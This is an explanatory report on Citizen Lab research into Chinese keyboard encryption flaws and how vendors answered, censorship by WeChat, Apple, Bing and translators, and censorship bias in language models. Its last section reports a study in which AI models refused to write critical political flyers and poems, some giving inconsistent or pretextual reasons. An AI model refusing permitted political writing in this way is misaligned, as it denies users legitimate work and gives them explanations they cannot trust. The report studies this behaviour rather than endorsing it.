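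The researchers notified Tencent about QQ Pinyin, another of its keyboards, and about the customised Sogou apps on other companies' phones. They also sent it a list of 28 other Android apps that referred to Sogou's server but that they had not tested. Tencent asked them to wait until the end of March 2024 while it moved these products to HTTPS, "with the exception of end-of-life products". They agreed, which gave it 129 days in all. On 1 April QQ Pinyin still had the flaw. Tencent had not updated it since 2020 and may have regarded it as retired, but people could still download it.

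### Updates that never reached the phone

When Tencent fixed Sogou in July 2023, the customised versions on Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo phones kept the old encryption. The Citizen Lab published the details of a working attack on 9 August, before people with these phones could get a fix. The researchers had not yet examined the customised versions, and Tencent, which supplied them, was in a better position to know that they were vulnerable. They were still vulnerable when the researchers tested them later that year. Tencent later maintained that it had already fixed the flaw by the time of the August report, which is hard to reconcile with those tests.

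Vivo and Xiaomi never replied, but by 1 April 2024 every exploitable app on the Vivo and Xiaomi phones tested had received at least a partial fix. The companies' suppliers probably did much of this work. Tencent told the researchers on 5 January that it had provided upgraded versions of the customised Sogou apps, and Xiaomi's iFlytek keyboard used the same server that iFlytek had repaired in November.

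OPPO communicated more. It wrote on 3 December that it had fixed its Sogou keyboard on ColorOS 14, its newest operating system, but needed more time for older versions. The researchers' phone ran version 13.1, so they could not check the fix until OPPO extended it to that version.

App store restrictions also kept some users from getting updates. Samsung's store already had a newer version of the Baidu keyboard, but only for devices in China, so the researchers' tablet in Canada couldn't get it. Samsung then added the app to its global store, but users had to sign in with a Samsung account to receive the update. Citizen Lab recommended that stores require no account for security updates and never block them by region for an app that is already installed.

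The default keyboard on Honor's phone was a Baidu app with the old fixed key, and the phone's app store offered no way to update it. Honor replied on 5 December that it relied on Baidu to patch the problem, and suggested that the researchers report it to Baidu and negotiate publication with Baidu. They had already written to Baidu twice. On 7 March 2024 they told Honor that Baidu had not answered, and that installing Baidu's latest keyboard would remove the most serious flaw. The published correspondence with Honor ends there, and the phone was still vulnerable on 1 April.

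### Baidu's reply

Baidu answered on 24 April 2024, the day after publication. It apologised, said the notices had gone unnoticed in a business mailbox, and gave a new address for security reports. This plausibly explains the silence, but Baidu could also have heard about the findings from Samsung. Samsung had worked with Baidu on the update in January, and told the researchers in February that it had asked Baidu about their findings and received no answer either.

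Baidu said the Sogou report prompted it to check its own keyboards in 2023. It said it found no such flaw in its public version, only in old customised versions for phone makers, which it began to repair at once. The claim about the public version is wrong for Windows. The notice of 3 October 2023, which Citizen Lab (2024) later published, reported that eavesdroppers could decrypt what people typed into Baidu's Windows app. Baidu may have been referring to its public Android and iPhone apps, which already used a stronger scheme.

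Baidu fixed the Windows app. By the second notice, on 22 November, Citizen Lab (2024) had found that a newer version used the stronger scheme. If nobody at Baidu had read the first notice, the company's own review must have led to the change.

Baidu also said that it had fixed the Honor version in September 2023 and that Honor was distributing the fix through operating system updates. Baidu asked the researchers to retest with MagicOS 7.0 or later. Their phone ran the older Magic UI 6.1.0, so Baidu could have finished a fix that this phone never received. But that would not explain why Honor's security team was still waiting for Baidu to patch the flaw in December.

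The rest of the dispute concerned the stronger scheme, which the researchers had given an exclamation mark in their table. Baidu objected that the mark could mislead the public, because the researchers had not managed to decrypt anyone's typing. It defended the scheme as faster than standard encryption. The app contains the server's public key, so it can encrypt and send text without first exchanging messages to agree on a key. Baidu said this made a noticeable difference in remote areas and on underground trains, where connections are poor. It offered to fix the scheme if anyone could show that an eavesdropper could recover users' text.

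In its answer of 15 May, Citizen Lab (2024) stood by its finding and listed four standard protections that the scheme lacked:

- Encrypting the same text twice should give different results, but Baidu's app reused the same key and starting value, sometimes for over 24 hours. An eavesdropper could tell when two messages, or two blocks in the same position, were identical.
- A small change in the text should change the encrypted version completely.
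- The theft of the server's private key should not expose old messages, but with Baidu's scheme it would.
- The server should detect tampering, but Baidu used only a simple checksum that an attacker could get around.

The second weakness came from Baidu's change to a standard way of using AES. To encrypt *P*, block *i* of a message, the standard method encrypts a counter, *v* + *i*, and combines the result with the text, giving *P* ⊕ *E*(*v* + *i*). Baidu instead combined the text with the counter and then encrypted the result, giving *E*(*P* ⊕ (*v* + *i*)). If the text changes in step with the counter, the changes cancel out. The researchers gave an example in which two neighbouring blocks differed by one bit but produced the same encrypted block.

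They also answered the argument about speed. QUIC, a newer internet protocol that uses TLS, needs one fewer round trip than older methods to set up a connection, and none when an app reconnects to a server it has used before. Baidu's scheme would still save a round trip on the first connection, which seems a small gain compared with the protections it gives up.

Baidu was right that nobody had demonstrated a full attack on the newer scheme, but the researchers had not claimed one. Their table used an exclamation mark for weaknesses in the encryption and a cross for a working attack. Baidu's offer also meant that the company would replace each home-made scheme only after outsiders had broken it, when hundreds of millions of devices already depended on it.

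Citizen Lab's *Chinese Keyboard App Vulnerabilities Explained* advised users to avoid Baidu keyboards in general, switch from QQ Pinyin immediately, and disable the preinstalled keyboard on Honor phones. Those with particular reason to worry could use Google's or Apple's keyboard, neither of which sends keystrokes to a server for suggestions.

### Beyond one app at a time

After eight years of reporting such flaws, the researchers wrote in the Sogou report that coordinated disclosures were "sorely inadequate" to protect people who use Chinese apps. Their later results were more encouraging, and by 1 April 2024 they had working attacks against only two of the products they had reported, QQ Pinyin and Honor's keyboard. But they had found many of these flaws by testing one copied or customised app after another, and their searches turned up 43 more apps that referred to Sogou's or Baidu's servers.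 They lacked the capacity to test them all, and they would never have guessed that keyboards were so poorly protected.

The researchers also considered why so many developers had made similar mistakes. They thought deliberate government backdoors were unlikely, because the keystrokes already went to servers under Chinese jurisdiction and the flaws let foreign spies read them too. Chinese authorities had also looked for such problems. A 2020 report by CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response centre, found that 60% of 50 banking apps sent user data without any encryption.

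The researchers thought a better explanation was that the keyboards dated from before 2013, when TLS was less widespread and had real problems, and that later advice from English-speaking cryptographers was slow to spread. They suggested that international standards bodies do more to involve Chinese engineers. Huawei's staff are especially active in those bodies, and its keyboards had no known flaw, though the researchers called this a single data point. Cost does not explain the delay, since iFlytek switched to HTTPS in a day.

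In August 2024, Wang and Knockel called on hackers around the world to help bring HTTPS to neglected groups of apps in *The not-so-silent type*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference. Most of the remedies in the researchers' report aim instead to make unsafe apps easier to spot without a full audit of each one.

Phones could restrict what keyboards can do. An iPhone keyboard cannot use the internet until its user grants it "Full Access". Android shows the same broad warning for every keyboard, whether or not the keyboard sends anything to a server. The researchers recommended that Android adopt Apple's approach. They also considered requiring a permission for any app that sends data without the operating system's TLS, but saw serious objections. An old phone's built-in TLS may be less secure than an up-to-date app's, and the rule would put a warning on apps such as Signal, a messenger whose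 non-standard encryption is excellent.

The researchers asked phone makers to audit other companies' keyboards before preinstalling them. This would give the work to companies that, unlike outside researchers, can refuse to ship an app.

App stores could require keyboard developers to declare either that they encrypt everything they send or that they send nothing. Google's Play Store already let developers make the first declaration, but it was optional, and Baidu, which made the only tested keyboard available there, had not done so. A false declaration would give the store grounds to remove the app, and regulators or users grounds to take the company to court, but someone would still have to test the app to find out that it was false.

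## How did companies answer findings of censorship, including in AI systems?

No keyboard maker argued that its app should leak keystrokes, but censorship is often deliberate. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* notes that platforms around the world censor to comply with local law. A company can therefore accept all of the researchers' findings and still deny that anything needs fixing. To end the censorship, it would have to change a policy, and it might lose its business in the country concerned.

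The Citizen Lab also gives companies less time to answer findings of censorship than the 45 days it usually allows for security vulnerabilities. For its first report on Apple and its report on Microsoft's Bing, it sent each company questions, promised to publish the reply in full, and published its report nine days later. There is less reason to wait because attackers can't exploit a list of forbidden words.

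The WeChat, Apple and Bing studies all examined whether censorship designed for mainland China also affected people elsewhere, where Chinese law could not justify it.

### WeChat

Tencent's WeChat censors accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, even if the owner later switches to a foreign one. Earlier research had found no sign that this system affected other accounts. In Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Knockel, Christopher Parsons, Lotus Ruan and colleagues tested whether Tencent inspected the files those other accounts sent one another. Such inspection was hard to detect because it has no visible effect unless a file is blocked.

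WeChat recognizes a forbidden file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the hash is already on a blacklist, WeChat blocks the file immediately. Otherwise it analyzes the contents and adds the hash to the blacklist if it finds something sensitive. For documents, this analysis happened only after delivery, so WeChat would deliver a new document about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the first time it was sent and block it the second time.

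The researchers used this delay to detect the inspection. They sent a new document naming Falun Gong to a group of three accounts with Canadian phone numbers, and then to a group that included a Chinese account. In all three trials, WeChat immediately blocked the document in the second group. When the researchers had sent more than 100 new documents directly to a Chinese account, WeChat had blocked none of them. WeChat must therefore have analyzed the three documents when only the Canadian accounts had them.

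The results for images were less clear-cut because WeChat could sometimes recognise a new image the first time it was sent. The researchers made copies of a banned cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident and Nobel laureate, adding random data that changed the hash but not the picture. WeChat blocked 49 of 60 copies sent directly to a Chinese account, and all 60 of those that had first been sent between Canadian accounts. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

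The next experiment used a known weakness in MD5, the old hash function WeChat relied on, that lets anyone make two different images with the same hash. The researchers made pairs of these images, one sensitive and one harmless. They sent 20 sensitive images between the Canadian accounts, and a minute later sent the matching harmless images to a group with a Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images. It blocked none of another 20 whose matching sensitive images nobody had sent, so only the shared hash can explain the result.

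In all ten trials, WeChat still blocked a document an hour after the sender had recalled it. The researchers found no censorship between foreign accounts and no evidence that the Chinese government had ordered the inspection. Their method could not show whether WeChat treated ordinary text messages the same way.

The researchers sent eight questions to Tencent's international data protection office on 20 January 2020 and a reminder on 3 February. The office had not replied when the report came out in May. One researcher also requested their own data under Canadian privacy law. Staff at Tencent's Singapore company helped the researcher export contacts and account details, but did not answer questions about hashes or sharing data with Tencent in China. Tencent's office in Shenzhen never replied.

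Tencent might have been able to defend the inspection under its broadly worded privacy policy and terms of service, but it did not tell foreign users about the inspection in either document. The Citizen Lab cited the finding again in 2022 and mentioned no change. Tencent repaired its Sogou keyboard within two months of a security report in 2023.

### Apple's engravings

Apple lets customers add a short engraving to products such as iPads, and its website rejects some messages as the customer types them. For Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021), researchers submitted 505,902 words and phrases to Apple's online stores for six regions. They had collected these from censored Chinese apps and open-source projects. When a store rejected a word or phrase, a program trimmed it character by character until it isolated the part that triggered the rejection.

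The research uncovered 1,105 rules that Apple used to filter engravings. In mainland China, 458 of them targeted political content. Apple also applied 174 of those in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan, where customers could not engrave "Chairman Mao" or "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" in Chinese. The researchers knew of no law in Taiwan that required this filtering, and they found no rules targeting political content in Japan, Canada or the United States.

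Apple did not seem to understand everything it was censoring. Its mainland list included a fan website that had been offline since 2005, insults aimed at an online game's customer service staff, and ten people surnamed Zhang, most of no obvious political importance. Long sequences of entries that included these also appeared in lists from a NetEase game and a live-streaming program, so Apple probably copied parts of its list from these or related lists. The Hong Kong and Taiwan lists contained words in simplified characters, which those stores did not let customers engrave anyway, so Apple probably made both lists by deleting entries from the mainland one.

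Jane Horvath (2021), Apple's chief privacy officer, replied the day before publication. She wrote that Apple had no single global list of blocked terms, that its teams assessed local laws and cultural sensitivities, and that "no third parties or government agencies have been involved". She said the process relied largely on manual curation and sometimes led to mistaken rejections. Her letter did not mention politics, Hong Kong or Taiwan. The ten blocked names with the surname Zhang are hard to reconcile with careful manual curation, although Horvath said the teams used information from a range of sources, which could include lists found online.

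Knockel and Ruan repeated the test of Apple's engraving filters in February 2022 for Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022). Apple had removed 31 rules in Taiwan, nearly all of them political, and the researchers found no political censorship left there. The political filter remained in Hong Kong, where customers could not engrave "freedom of the press" or the name of Han Zheng, a senior Chinese official, even to praise him.

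The Taiwan rules look like a mistake that Apple corrected once it knew about them. Apple learned about the Hong Kong rules at the same time but kept them. Hong Kong's National Security Law lets police order companies to delete content, but Citizen Lab found nothing in it that requires companies to screen messages in advance. It knew of no other major American technology company that did so there. The researchers considered whether Apple was protecting customers from prosecution, but found no public policy saying so. They thought it plausible that Apple wanted to please the Chinese government, but could not confirm this without records of Apple's dealings with Beijing. They sent Apple a second letter on 11 March and had no answer by 22 March.

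### Bing's search suggestions

Microsoft censors its search engine, Bing, in China to comply with the law there. In Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), Knockel and Ruan tested whether the censorship also affected the suggestions Bing offers people in North America as they type. They collected the names of people whose Wikipedia articles had at least 1,000 views in a month and entered each name in three slightly different ways. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it even though users in that region had searched for it at least 35 times in six months.

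A single missing suggestion could be a glitch, so the researchers looked for a pattern. In the United States, Bing censored 32 names written in Chinese characters, and 30 of them were politically sensitive in China. Of 120 randomly chosen names that were equally popular but not censored, 11 were politically sensitive there. If Bing had been dropping names without regard to politics, the probability of a difference this large would have been 2.6 × 10^-20.

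Names in Latin letters were harder to interpret. Of 641 censored names, 436 belonged to people the researchers linked to eroticism, such as pornographic actors, and a rule against the word "dick" seemed to have blocked Dick Cheney's name. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, too few for a conclusive result. Bing might also simply have handled Chinese names badly, so the researchers compared only names in pinyin. All eight censored pinyin names were political, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a million.

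Microsoft replied on 17 May 2022, a week after the researchers wrote. It told Vice that it had fixed a "technical error" that hid some valid suggestions from a small number of users. It said it could not reproduce the other examples and that suggestions largely reflected what local users searched for. The company added that "not seeing an autosuggestion does not mean it has been blocked". That is true of any one name, but it does not explain why so many of the missing names were political. Microsoft did not answer Vice's question about why suggestions were missing for users in the United States.

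On 18 May, after receiving the reply, the researchers entered all 366 possible dates. In the American version, only "june fourth", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, produced no suggestions. This is good evidence that political censorship continued, although the test did not include the original names. Knockel told Vice that he was glad Microsoft had found and fixed an error, but knew of no change in Bing's overall tendency to censor outside China.

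DuckDuckGo, a search engine that takes suggestions from Bing, had some of the same gaps. It told Vice that it did not censor anything unless the law required it and would work to correct any suggestions that were not working properly, although Microsoft controlled the data.

The researchers could not determine why the censorship had spread. Much of Bing's development team was in China, and its staff might have considered such filtering normal or failed to notice it. Search data from censored Chinese users might also have influenced suggestions elsewhere, but that would not explain why Xi Jinping's name was missing, since people in China had no reason to avoid searching for their president. The list of censored names also changed over time, which made a deliberate worldwide policy less likely. Microsoft had blamed "accidental human error" in 2021, when Bing showed users outside China no images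 of "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square.

Citizen Lab doubted that fixing individual errors would be enough as long as Microsoft ran censored and uncensored versions of the same service. Microsoft could stop censoring Bing in China, which would break Chinese law, or separate the Chinese service completely. It had faced a similar problem with Skype, whose Chinese version censored and monitored messages, including those exchanged with people abroad. That ended only when Microsoft stopped building censorship into the Chinese version.

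Knockel has also studied restrictions unrelated to China. In *Banned Books* (2024), Knockel and five colleagues examined how Amazon's American store refuses to ship certain books to certain countries. Amazon may be unable to lift a restriction if a country's law forbids the book, but it can still tell customers the real reason.

### Translation services

Samuel Ruo, Knockel and Zoë Reichert tested five online translators available in China for *Lost in Translation* (2024): Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. They entered test text to find which words caused a service to withhold its translation. They discovered 11,634 different censorship rules, according to Lantern, an online collection of findings from censorship research. All five services left out content, and only Alibaba displayed a notice, the cryptic "Query csi check not pass". People who need a translator usually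 cannot read the original, so they may not notice a missing sentence.

Lantern reports that Tencent's translator withheld its entire output if the text contained any of 15 forms of Xi Jinping's name. The translator enforced 4 to 5% of its rules inconsistently, perhaps because its servers were running different lists. If a retest found a word unblocked, the reason might therefore have been a different server rather than a change of policy.

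Joanna Chiu's Rest of World article *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'* (2024) reported that Bing's search and translation services in China censored more extensively than their Chinese competitors. The ranking depends on the measure, since Youdao had the most censorship rules of the five translators. Lantern's entries on the study describe how the filters behaved but not how the companies responded.

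Some of Youdao's rules were strings that no person would have written, including one character repeated six times and followed by several unrelated ones. These strings suggest that Youdao used a classifier, a program trained on examples to identify text to block, alongside its keyword list. A company cannot delete a single phrase from a classifier the way Apple could delete "Chairman Mao" from its Taiwan list.

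### Language models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can reproduce censorship without any filter. It learns to write from an enormous collection of text, and if censors have removed criticism of a government from that text, the model has less criticism to learn from. Mohamed Ahmed and Knockel raised this possibility in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024). In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), they designed a censorship detector to study the effect and warned that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to give answers that align with the state. The Citizen Lab's announcement of that paper doesn't mention any notice to developers or any reply from them.

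Researchers outside the Citizen Lab have since tested this explanation. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in Nature, combined six studies. Models were more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers looked more closely at China. They found text scripted or curated by the Chinese state in datasets used to train models. When they trained an open-weight model, which others can download and retrain, on more of this text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also answered such questions more positively in Chinese than in English.

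The retraining experiment provides the strongest evidence because the researchers controlled what the model learned. The results from commercial models fit the same explanation but could also have other causes, such as later training by the developer.

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, tested what AI models refuse to write. It put seven questions about governments and leaders to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It sent the questions from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States. When asked for critical flyers and poems, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

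Some refusals cited local law. Google's Gemini 3 Pro would not write a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy. Other refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, yet the models that gave this reason wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Oversight Board cautioned that a model's explanation for its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause, which could be the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these.

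A developer might also consider some of these refusals correct. Answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often cited the danger to the user, the same defence that the Citizen Lab considered for Apple in Hong Kong. That danger is a reasonable concern for someone planning to protest in Bangkok, but a weak reason to refuse someone writing from Australia. The Board asked companies to publish their policies on government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy had affected an answer. Neither its executive summary nor the abstract of the Nature paper includes replies from developers.

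Even a developer that wanted to remove the bias could not do it with a single patch. It could add uncensored text to the training data, train the model further on better answers, or change the model's standing instructions. Any of these might alter answers on other subjects, and a change that worked for a flyer requested in English might not work for a question in Chinese. To retest the model, researchers would have to repeat many prompts in several languages and compare how often it refused and how slanted its answers were. A lower refusal rate would not show that the remaining answers were free of bias. The developer might also replace the model before the retesting was finished.
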